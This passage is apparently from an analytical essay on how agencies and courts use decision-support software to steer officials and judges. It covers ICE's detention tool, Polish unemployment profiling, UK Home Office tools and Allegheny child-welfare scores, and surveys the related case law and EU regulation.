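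On March 31, 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein barred the office from applying the no-release policy in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. The office had to return to its practice before June 2017 of assessing whether each person's risk justified detention, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The order was not a final judgment, since a preliminary injunction is a temporary order that a court can make when plaintiffs seem likely to win. The plaintiffs soon went back to court and accused ICE of ignoring the injunction in an ACLU press release, *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*.

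The two sides settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) announced that ICE had agreed to consider each case individually. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) adds that ICE also had to train its officers, share quarterly figures and record the reasons for each initial decision on a worksheet. When the tool made no recommendation, supervisors could no longer detain someone without explaining why. The settlement covered only people arrested by the New York office who had not yet had a bond hearing.

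In March 2025 the plaintiffs alleged that ICE had broken the agreement. According to their figures, reported in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent, which implies about 500 cases. Joe Biden was president for most of this period, so the practice had outlasted the administration that removed the release option.

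Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. According to Newsday, he wrote that the statistics indicated the office "has not changed its policies or practices" in any meaningful way. He ordered ICE to comply and, as The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports, kept the agency under monitoring until it does.

The order concerns how officials decide, so ICE could restore the release option and still violate the order by detaining everyone. ICE could also comply without changing the software if supervisors considered release on their own initiative.

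### How the edits became public

ICE did not announce the edits to the people they affected. Evans, Koulish and their colleagues asked for the scoring rules in 2014, and the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it had no such records. They sued, and signed a settlement on January 19, 2017, the day before Trump took office. The department eventually gave them more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training materials, many of which Evans and Koulish have put online.

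The documents also revealed an apparent coding error. The tool treated people who had violated a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not put them in that category. Thousands of people may have lost the chance of release on bond as a result. Detainees' lawyers could have challenged the mistake, but they did not know how the tool classified their clients.

Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had removed the release option, a year after the agency did so. An ICE spokesperson, Matthew Bourke, confirmed the removal to Vice but said that the tool could still make recommendations about bond. The New York data contradict this, because none of the 11,185 cases after February 13, 2015 contains a bond recommendation. The NYCLU had to sue to get those data, which made it possible to find the exact date of both edits and compare the tool's recommendations with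 officials' decisions. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about policy changes they make through software as about any others.

ICE does not appear to have stated publicly whether it still uses the RCA in 2026, or what the current version can recommend.

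## Are agency officials easier to steer than judges?

ICE halved its releases by editing a tool, while judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania largely did not follow the tools they were given. This difference may depend less on whether an agency or a court makes the decision than on the rules that protect or expose the person who signs it. Officials usually have bosses and judges usually do not, but Chinese judges have superiors who appraise them, and American federal judges followed their sentencing guidelines closely while the guidelines were legally binding. The two explanations can be compared using agency tools in Poland, Britain and Pittsburgh, and a group of American judges who work inside an agency.

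### Polish clerks and the unemployed

In 2000 Poland handed its employment offices to local governments, and the labor ministry lost the power to give their staff orders. The ministry could still propose laws and supply software, and in 2014 it used both to influence who got help finding work. From then until 2019, every office had to give each unemployed person a computerized interview that assigned them one of three "profiles".

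The ministry kept the scoring secret until a leak and a lawsuit exposed it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how it worked in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The software filled in eight of the questionnaire's 24 answers from the person's registration, and the clerk entered the other 16. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and a higher total meant that the person was supposedly less employable. Someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, and every woman received 1 point for her sex.

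People who scored up to 22 points were placed in profile I, those with 23 to 59 in profile II, and those with more in profile III. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training, apprenticeships and subsidized jobs. Those in profile I were mostly limited to the job-placement service. Those in profile III lost access to nearly all regular programs but kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

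Clerks had to justify changing a recommended profile but not accepting it. They changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles.

That figure makes the clerks look more passive than they were, because they entered most of the data and some of them chose answers with the result in mind. For example, a man whose answers total 61 points falls into profile III, which rules out a training course. If the clerk records that he registered mainly to find work, and not for health insurance, his total drops to 57 and he moves to profile II. No override appears in the records, so the clerk has nothing to justify. A duty to explain overrides can therefore lead clerks who disagree with a result to change the data instead, without making them disagree less often.

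The law required offices to match help to each person's needs, but the ministry also wanted a set distribution across the profiles, which the law did not mention. Officials adjusted the formula until it would put about 60 percent of the unemployed in profile II and 20 percent in each of the other two. In 2015 they quietly changed these targets to 70 and 15 percent, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed.

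The actual distribution was quite different. Figures from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, put 2 percent of the unemployed in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. The ministry could set the cut-offs for the whole country but could not dictate the answers people gave or clerks typed in.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office called the scheme's exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that had let a minister, instead of parliament, specify which personal data the offices would use. It also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The government withdrew profiling the following year, for reasons other than the clerks' deference.

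### British immigration caseworkers

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what its enforcement staff should do next about people it may be able to remove from the country. The tool follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. A manager chooses a type of action, such as preparing someone's removal, and can narrow the pool of cases. The software then ranks the cases by priority. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, and in some versions can put it on hold.

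Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, describes a tool whose recommendations are easier for caseworkers to accept than to reject. Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. In removal cases, staff have 5 days to reverse an acceptance but 20 days to reverse a rejection, so a decision in the person's favor can be reversed for four times as long. Managers can also run reports on everything that happened in the tool over periods of up to six months.

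According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said in a dispute over a freedom-of-information request that it encourages staff to reject the tool's unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until somebody enters the action in a separate casework system. The regulator accepted this account of the tool, though its ruling concerned only which documents the Home Office had to release.

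The training materials explain that reasons for rejections help find faults in the rules and the data. But mistaken acceptances can reveal faults too, and the Home Office could look for such mistakes by asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

Evidence of the tool's effect is thin. An internal evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working, but the published extracts do not include an override rate comparable with Poland's. Acceptance may have risen because the recommendations were better or because caseworkers checked them less. The evaluation also found that staff chose the catch-all reason "not listed" disproportionately often. If a caseworker can meet the duty to explain by picking that option from a menu, doing so takes a few seconds and the duty probably deters few people who feel strongly about a case.

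The Home Office gave its staff less choice with another tool, which advised on the GPS tags worn by foreign offenders facing deportation. At each quarterly review, the tool could recommend keeping the ankle tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker that scans the person's fingerprints. It could not recommend ending the monitoring, although staff were supposed to consider that too. A reviewer needed an authorizing officer's approval to switch someone to the handheld device, but only received feedback for keeping the ankle tag. The software also drafted the reviewer's reasons, in a sentence that weighed the person's criminal record and then said "I have decided it is proportionate".

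Over twelve weeks in 2023, staff carried out 1,768 of these reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9 percent of them, or about 16 cases. The law required the Home Office to monitor these people unless doing so was impractical or breached their human rights, so the rate might have been low even without the tool. Only a comparison with earlier reviews could show how much the missing option mattered. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved work, but Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that still referred to an automated recommendation.

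### Child-welfare workers in Pittsburgh

Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, departed from their tool much more openly. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 for each report of abuse or neglect. The score uses public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and only a supervisor can override it.

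*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of a county's decisions about which child welfare reports to investigate. Staff disagreed with the algorithm's score in about a third of cases. If the county had followed the score alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points.

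The study compares the workers with a hypothetical hotline without humans, so it does not show whether the workers and the tool together are fairer than the workers alone. It does show that the workers used their discretion, and interviews suggest how. The score did not reflect what the caller had alleged, so a family with a long public record could receive a high score over a trivial complaint. Workers who had heard the complaint adjusted for this.

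They also seem to have noticed when the score was wrong. For a time, a software fault made the tool display some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow a score if it was miscalculated, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

This is an exception to a discouraging body of research. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that rely on people to check such tools, including some from Allegheny. Green concluded that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot do this reliably. That research concerns people in general, including judges, so it gives no reason to expect officials to do worse than judges.

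Better information probably explains part of the Allegheny result. At Georgia State University, five advisers worked with software that flagged students at risk of failing. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Discretion in the Loop* that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts the software lacked, such as a student's money troubles. Their statistical test can rule out this kind of expertise but cannot prove it. The advisers also risked little by using their own judgment, because the software did not tell them what to do.

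But information cannot be the whole explanation. Polish clerks also interviewed people face to face and heard things the questionnaire did not cover, yet they almost never changed a profile openly. Whether officials act on what they know depends partly on the consequences they face for doing so.

### Judges who work for an agency

The US Social Security Administration has its own judges, who hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. These administrative law judges are agency employees and must follow its regulations. But they have much of the protection that court judges have, because by statute the agency may not rate their performance, and it can dismiss them only for good cause, which it must prove to a separate board.

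Since 1978 these judges have also had a decision aid that is stricter than any risk tool. To refuse benefits, a judge often has to find that the claimant could do some other job. Judges used to rely on job-market experts for this, but the agency replaced much of that testimony with a set of tables known as the grid. The judge determines the claimant's age, education, work experience and the heaviest work they can still do, and the grid gives a result of "disabled" or "not disabled".

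Under the grid, someone who left high school early, has done only unskilled work and can now manage only a sedentary job is classed as disabled at 50 but not at 49. However, the regulations do not allow judges to apply the age limits mechanically in borderline cases.

Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, challenged the grid after a judge used it to refuse her benefits. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It reasoned that if a question has the same answer for everyone, such as what kinds of jobs exist in the national economy, an agency need not reconsider it in every hearing. Judges still had to determine the facts about each claimant, and claimants could argue that the grid did not fit their case.

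A judge cannot override the grid when it fits, so an override rate would be a poor measure of the judge's freedom. Judges exercise discretion in making the findings that go into the grid. The judge in Campbell's case found that she could do light work. If the judge had found that she could do only sedentary work, the grid would have classed her as disabled, because she was in the 50 to 54 age group. Polish clerks could similarly change a profile by changing an answer. Unlike the clerks, a disability judge must defend the finding in a written decision, which a federal court can review if the claimant loses.

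The agency then tried to influence the judges themselves. In 1980 Congress passed an amendment, named after Senator Henry Bellmon, that required the agency to start reviewing its judges' decisions. This made sense because claimants appeal against refusals, but nobody appeals against a mistaken award. However, the agency began by reviewing the awards of the judges who granted benefits most often, and did not target judges who refused nearly everybody. A judge whose awards kept failing the review could expect counseling and a warning of possible further steps.

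The agency's targeting of judges with high award rates worked like a deviation alert with only an upper limit. Suppose two judges each decide 500 cases a year, and the right number of awards for both is 250. One grants 300 and the other 200, so each makes at least 50 mistakes. If the agency targets only the first judge, it can correct that judge's mistakes, but it also teaches both judges that refusing benefits is safer.

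The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), federal district judge Joyce Hens Green found that the agency's preoccupation with award rates could reasonably have made judges feel pressure to grant fewer claims. She saw no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in, but thought the pressure might have influenced some close cases. She held that the program had violated the spirit of the law that protects the judges' independence, though not any specific provision. By then the agency had stopped targeting individual judges in this way, so she issued no order against the program.

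The judges therefore obtained a rebuke of the agency but no injunction. Still, they had publicly accused their employer of interfering with their decisions and kept their jobs. Their legal protection made the agency's pressure easier to expose, though it did not stop the agency from applying it.

Protection also has a drawback, because superiors who are not allowed to question a judge's decisions can miss corruption. David Daugherty, a disability judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in fiscal year 2010 and refused benefits in only four. He later admitted taking illegal payments from a lawyer whose clients had received many of the awards. A simple statistical check would have singled him out.

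The agency now has software called Insight that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of problems. It can flag a citation of a regulation that does not exist, or a contradiction between a claimant's inability to stand for long and a listed job that requires standing. Unlike a deviation alert, Insight checks a draft only against the agency's rules and for internal contradictions, so a judge can correct every problem it flags and still award benefits.

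The agency has the data to add alerts for unusual awards. Such alerts would threaten these judges less than they threaten Chinese judges, partly because rating these judges' performance is banned. But the judges' protection is not secure. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it considered their layered protection against dismissal unconstitutional and would no longer defend it in court.

### What an override rate misses

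Override rates do not differ consistently between courts and agencies. Federal judges went below their binding guidelines on their own initiative almost as rarely as Polish clerks changed a profile. Virginia's judges rejected their risk tool's advice even more often than Allegheny's staff disagreed with a score.

The rates also don't show why people depart from the recommendations. When ICE's New York supervisors overrode more of the tool's recommendations in the spring of 2017, they were doing what the new administration wanted. Such overrides count as compliance when measuring how far the center controls its staff.

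An official may also ration overrides. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel (2026) models a caseworker who can depart from policy only a limited number of times before a deadline. The caseworker's best strategy is to make an exception whenever the benefit exceeds a threshold, and to adjust the threshold as exceptions and time run out. If every exception became twice as valuable, the threshold would also double and the caseworker would make the same number of exceptions. Overrides can therefore be rare even when each one is very beneficial and many deserving cases fall just short of the threshold.

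Pokharel also found that in actual records, override rates peak on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The need for exceptions probably doesn't follow that schedule, though weekend emergencies might explain some of the Monday peak. The pattern suggests that officials use up much of their discretion early and have less left for later cases.

### Courts and agencies compared

The working conditions of judges and officials differ on average, but there are large differences within each group.

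| Condition | Trial courts | US disability judges | Agency officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job security | US federal: for life; US states: elections or reappointment; China: subject to appraisal | Dismissal only for good cause | ICE, Home Office, Poland, Allegheny: ordinary employees |
| Who can reverse the decision | US: higher court; China: higher court | Agency's Appeals Council, then federal courts | ICE: supervisor, immigration judge; Poland: no separate appeal |
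| Who sees overrides | US: Sentencing Commission, for the guidelines; China: court leaders | No override of the grid; agency reviewers see awards | ICE: supervisors; Home Office: managers |
| Time per case | US bail: often minutes; sentencing: longer | About 3 to 4 hours | Poland: one interview; Allegheny: from a phone call |
| Public reasons | US sentences: usually; US bail: seldom; China: written judgment | Written decision, sent to the claimant | ICE: internal only; Home Office: internal only |
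| Who configures the tool | US: legislature or commission; China: courts and suppliers | The agency | ICE: headquarters; Poland: ministry; Allegheny: county |

The figure of 3 to 4 hours is a rough calculation. In 2007 the agency asked each disability judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year, which allows 2.9 to 4 hours per case in a 2,000-hour working year.

The last row shows the most consistent difference between judges and agency officials. American judges usually receive their tools from a legislature or commission that does not supervise their daily work. An agency's headquarters can configure the tool, monitor when staff override it, and manage those staff. ICE had all three powers. The Polish ministry did not employ the clerks, which may be why it relied so heavily on software. Chinese courts resemble agencies in this respect, because the institution that runs the tool also appraises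 the judge.

The strongest evidence that job title does not determine how easily people can be steered comes from those whose title stayed the same while their protection changed. Federal judges went below the sentencing guidelines far more often after the 2005 *Booker* ruling made the guidelines advisory. The disability judges are further evidence, because although they work inside an agency, their statutory protection helped them resist pressure that ordinary employees would have found harder to challenge.

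Allegheny fits this explanation less well. Its hotline staff often disagreed with their tool, although they have nothing like a judge's tenure. They could override most scores without permission, and the county had introduced the score as one piece of information among several. Protection therefore has to include more than job security. It also depends on whether staff may depart from the score without asking, who finds out when they do, and what those people can do about it. Unless researchers measure these conditions before they look at the overrides, a definition this broad can be made to fit any result.

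The cases are also a poor sample. Researchers learned how the Polish and ICE tools worked partly because campaigners and academics went to court, and Allegheny's tool is well known partly because the county let researchers study it. If an agency's staff follow a tool and nobody disputes it, researchers may never study it. The tools also differ in the decisions they are used for, their accuracy and the size of the caseload, and any of these could affect how often people override them. The comparison supports only the conclusion that, at least in these cases, institutional protection predicts resistance better than whether the institution is a court or an agency.

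The Social Security Administration would be a good place to test whether officials are easier to steer than judges. State examiners make the first decision on a disability claim under the same statute as the administrative law judges, but without the judges' protection. Researchers could give both groups identical files, attach a recommendation to a random half, and tell some participants that a superior would see every departure from a recommendation. If protection matters, that warning should change the examiners' decisions more than the judges'.

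## When is such control legitimate, and what can the law do about it?

The legal protection that helps honest judges resist pressure also protected David Daugherty, the disability judge who took illegal payments and granted almost every claim. Resisting a decision aid is therefore not good in itself, and using one to control judges and officials can be legitimate. Much depends on whether whoever configures the aid has the authority to steer the decision, and whether the people affected can find out about the steering and object.

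### Equality, democracy and corruption

People who do the same thing in the same circumstances have a claim to the same treatment, but they often don't get it when judges and officials use their discretion. In Houston, two magistrates with similar bail cases agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, notes that AI could in theory reduce both the inconsistency and the departures from policy that result from low-level officials' discretion.

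But software can treat cases alike only in the respects it records. *Street-Level Algorithms* argues that nobody can prescribe the right response to every situation, because frontline decisions often involve nuance or extenuating circumstances. The benefits claimant who spent two months in hospital looked like a cheat until the official read the letter. A language model might read the letter too, but it could not take into account what nobody wrote down. This is a strong objection to forcing uniform results, but a weaker one to asking an official to look at a case again.

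Another argument for central control is that voters elect governments to change policy but don't elect caseworkers. The sociologist Max Weber thought an ideal civil servant should carry out an order as if they agreed with it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that, in return, officials bear little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. The Boston housing staff who kept favoring their traditional clients used their discretion to obstruct racial integration.

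This argument supports only policies that voters can see. Kentucky's legislature put its recommendation of lenient bail into a public statute, so anyone who disliked it knew whom to blame. ICE removed the "release" recommendation from its tool without telling the public. The argument is also weaker for courts, because a minister may not tell a judge how long to imprison a particular thief, even though a legislature may change the penalty for theft.

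Unsupervised discretion can also hide prejudice and corruption, as it did in Daugherty's case. But a central tool can be biased too, and it applies the same bias wherever it is used. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the Dutch government presented its system for detecting childcare benefits fraud as a replacement for discretionary human judgment, and argues that such systems often build in bias. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator of risk.

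Suppose 100 officials each handle four late reports a year from claimants who were in hospital, 400 claimants in all. If each official has a 10 percent chance of misreading the rule on illness, about ten will misread it and about 40 claimants will suffer. If one configurer makes the choice for everyone and has the same chance of error, the average is still 40, but there is a 90 percent chance that nobody suffers and a 10 percent chance that all 400 do.

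A more careful configurer, with a 2 percent chance of error, would cut the average to eight. This is a benefit of centralization, although the worst case is still 400. In that case, one correction can help everyone, but the error may take longer to find because no claimant can point to a neighbor who was treated better.

### When every official has the same temperament

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argued in 2017 that agencies benefit from employing people with different moral dispositions. Some officials process claims efficiently and stay detached, while others take a claimant's side or watch for cheats. As Schmitz and Bryson summarize the benefit, these officials correct and complement one another, and some will question an instruction or blow the whistle.

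Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, likens many of the AI systems that agencies use to an indifferent bureaucrat, and warns that they can make officials' moral dispositions too uniform. An official who disliked a harsh practice might once have argued with colleagues about it, but fewer officials have a reason to do so if a tool proposes the same outcome to all of them. Schmitz and Bryson add that better information processing cannot replace variety in moral dispositions and may threaten it. They also suspect that "indifferent" is too generous, since an AI system may favor its provider's interests.

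When officials differ in temperament, a claimant's outcome depends partly on luck, because the file may go to a sympathetic official or a suspicious one. These differences are most useful where officials can affect one another's decisions, for example when a second official reviews a disputed case. An agency that wants consistency could standardize its first decisions and preserve a variety of temperaments among reviewers.

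### Which decisions can an agency standardize?

Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, treats the legitimacy of such control as a constitutional question as well as a technical one, asking which decisions agencies may standardize and which must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights. The article proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them and citizens keep their rights to an explanation and an appeal.

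If agencies applied this test to whole decisions, they could standardize very few of those discussed here, because bail, prison, detention and benefits all involve rights. Leaving an official in charge doesn't guarantee much either. ICE's tool, for example, only gave advice, and a supervisor signed every decision.

The test is more useful when applied to the separate parts of a decision. Under the disability grid that the US Supreme Court upheld in *Heckler v. Campbell*, the agency settled what jobs exist and judges found the facts about each claimant. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency could set how many weeks make a report late, but could not decide in advance whether a particular claimant meant to hide the money.

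Green would also consider how trustworthy the tool is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is unreliable, Green would leave the decision entirely to humans. If only one of these is true, the agency should use the tool only where careful research shows that it improves people's decisions.

### A rule people can read and a setting they cannot

A cut-off may be harder to challenge in software than in a regulation, even when both produce the same decisions. A regulation has a date and an author, and a lawyer can read it before a hearing, argue that it does not cover the client, or ask a court to strike it down. If the cut-off is a software setting, the lawyer may be able to challenge only the official's reasons in an individual case.

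In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one. From 2006 to 2008 the published policy favored releasing foreign prisoners who were awaiting deportation, but staff followed the unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. The court awarded the two claimants only nominal damages, because the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy anyway. A secret software setting that contradicts published guidance should be unlawful for the same reason, but a court can rule on it only if somebody discovers it.

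It also matters who can read the setting. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare AI in Chinese courts with AI in American, British and Australian ones. They argue that transparency helps the parties contest a decision in common-law courts, while in China it makes the process visible to supervisors. A complete record of settings and overrides could therefore count as transparent in China even if no defendant saw it.

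### The Croatian judgments that could not leave the court

European law gives judges strong protection from control by their colleagues. In *Hann-Invest* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered three insolvency-related cases from Croatia's Commercial Court of Appeal. In each case, a panel of three judges had decided unanimously and signed the judgment, but then had to send it to a registration service. A registrations judge, appointed by the court's president and unknown to the parties, refused to register any of the judgments.

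In the first case, the registrations judge cited earlier decisions on both sides and favored one. In the second, the contrary decisions were newer than the one in dispute, because the service had held back the panel's judgment while releasing the later ones. In the third, the registrations judge cited no conflicting decision and simply disagreed with the panel. That panel reconsidered and reached the same result. The court's commercial section then met, adopted a binding "legal position" contrary to that result, and sent the case back for the panel to decide accordingly.

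The Croatian courts had justified registration as a way to keep case law consistent. The CJEU accepted that aim but rejected the method. It held that judges need protection from undue influence, direct or indirect, within their own court. Only the panel responsible for a case may decide it, and the parties must be able to argue every point that determines the outcome. The registrations judge's intervention came after the panel had finished deliberating, had no basis in legislation and followed no clear objective criteria. The section meeting consisted mainly of judges from outside the panel, and the parties could not address it.

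The ruling leaves courts a lawful way to resolve conflicts. A judge outside the panel may refer a case to a larger panel if the first panel has not yet deliberated, legislation clearly states when such referrals are allowed, and the parties can take part. In *New Frontiers for Article 19(1) TEU*, Bačić Selanec and Petrić call the ruling the most important judgment for Croatia since the country joined the EU.

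### What the ruling implies for deviation alerts

The reasoning in *Hann-Invest* can be applied to alerts, although the case does not concern software and binds only EU countries. An alert that only the judge sees probably passes, because nobody outside the panel intervenes. A system that holds back a judgment until the court's president approves the departure has the same role as the registrations judge in that case and should fail. The Chinese platforms that Luo describes, on which judges must justify a departure to court leaders before proceeding, would be very hard to defend under this ruling.

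The harder case is an alert that sends the president a copy but no power to stop the judgment. Even if the president never mentions it, a judge whose appraisals the president writes has reason to worry about the copy, and the CJEU requires rules that exclude indirect influence as well as instructions. A court could reply that a published band is more objective than a registrations judge's opinion. That would answer one objection, but the alert would still come after the judge had decided, and the parties would still be unable to respond.

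The parties' right to be heard may also apply to similar-case systems. The ruling suggests that if a list of earlier cases determines the outcome, the parties should be able to see and dispute the list.

Punishing judges who attract alerts would raise a further problem. In a March 2025 case about the withdrawal of about 70 cases from a Polish judge, the CJEU required "objective and precise criteria" for such a step, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules withdrawal of cases from a judge must be "justified"*. Yibin's rule that leaders may replace a judge "when necessary" would probably not meet that standard.

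### The American answer in Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Eric Loomis had objected that he could not test his score because the company kept the formula secret. The court held that COMPAS may inform a sentence but not determine it, and it required each score to come with a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

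Green finds a contradiction in allowing a score to support only the sentence a judge would have chosen anyway. Under that limit, there is no reason to use the score, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green also cites evidence that people who defer to automated advice often do not realize it, so a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is hard to rely on.

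The American test, from *Loomis*, is whether the judge was free to reject the score, whereas the test in *Hann-Invest* is whether anyone else could interfere. The American test does little to limit whoever configures the tool. That person can lower a cut-off or start monitoring overrides, and each judge can still truthfully say that the final choice was their own.

### Officials must keep listening

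Officials have less independence to protect than judges, so the law mostly regulates how they use their discretion. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, finds that EU, US and Spanish law do not prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, and looks for limits in the duty of care, the duty to give reasons and judicial review.

Common-law courts also apply a rule against fettering discretion, under which officials may not follow a policy so rigidly that they stop considering exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but the Board refused it a grant because the Board's policy was not to subsidize items that cost less than £25 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970. It held that an authority with a great many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to count as a rule, as long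 as the authority will listen to anyone with something new to say.

A recommendation that officials really can reject passes this test. A tool that leaves out an outcome the official is supposed to consider is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Home Office's tool for GPS tags, for example, could not recommend ending the monitoring. But the agency can point to its override button as proof that it still listens, and a court that reviews one decision may not see how rarely officials use it. If the claimant wins, the usual remedy is a new decision, which can reach the same result.

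### Software as an unannounced regulation

American agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and explain the final version. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts internal rules of procedure and general statements of policy that leave officials free to decide otherwise. An agency can argue that a decision aid falls under one of these exemptions because it only advises.

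In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that one of its computer models was non-binding policy. The agency used the model to predict whether industrial waste would contaminate groundwater. The court found that the agency had in practice treated the model as binding, so it should have let the public comment on the model before using it.

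By this reasoning, ICE's removal of the release recommendation looks like a regulation, since officials almost never rejected advice to detain. ICE could answer that supervisors kept their legal discretion. The dispute would then depend on records of how often supervisors overrode the tool, which outsiders usually cannot get without suing. *McLouth* is also little help against a tool like Kentucky's, which changed many decisions even though judges often rejected its advice.

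### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The obvious way around this rule is to have a person sign the decision. The CJEU (2023) partly blocked this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The agency cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell her how it had weighed the facts, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

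The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, and the lender generally would not have the information to give one. The same gap can arise in an agency when headquarters says that the official decided and the official does not know how the tool works.

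A decision of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) report in *Explaining credit scores* that in February 2025 the court added instructions on the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people can demand. An explanation of one person's score might not reveal that the agency had changed a cut-off the month before.

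Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling to a public agency. The country's employment service had built a tool that sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects, and the data protection authority banned it in 2020. A lower court lifted the ban, partly because the service had told advisers not to accept the results without question. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025, *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*). It held that the score could still be decisive in practice despite such instructions.

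The lower court reconsidered the case and approved the tool in September 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports the court's findings that advisers always interviewed the jobseeker, could correct the result, and could see an explanation of it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the service tracked changes so that it could step in if advisers accepted results routinely. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) adds that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. The service gained little from winning because, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports, it had already had to delete the tool's data and the project had ended.

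These safeguards were better than Poland's, but they mainly show what the advisers were allowed to do. Polish clerks were also allowed to change a profile, and they changed fewer than 4 percent. A sample of real decisions would be better evidence of whether advisers "draw strongly" on a score. The test can also miss central control. Officials who reject a tool's advice half the time probably do not draw strongly on it, but whoever sets the cut-off can still change thousands of outcomes in the cases where officials follow the advice.

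### The AI Act and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act treats several decision aids as high-risk, including systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems that help officials examine asylum and visa applications. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. People overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for such uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

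Two features of the Act limit its effect on configurers. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a points checklist like Kentucky's or Poland's would probably not be covered. It also exempts some systems that detect deviations from earlier patterns of decisions, if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The supplier of a deviation alert could try to use this exemption, but the attempt might fail because the exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, and predicting a defendant's sentence from personal facts may count as profiling. If a court president carried out the "proper human review", that would also conflict with *Hann-Invest*, which restricts such reviews.

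### France protects judges from the public

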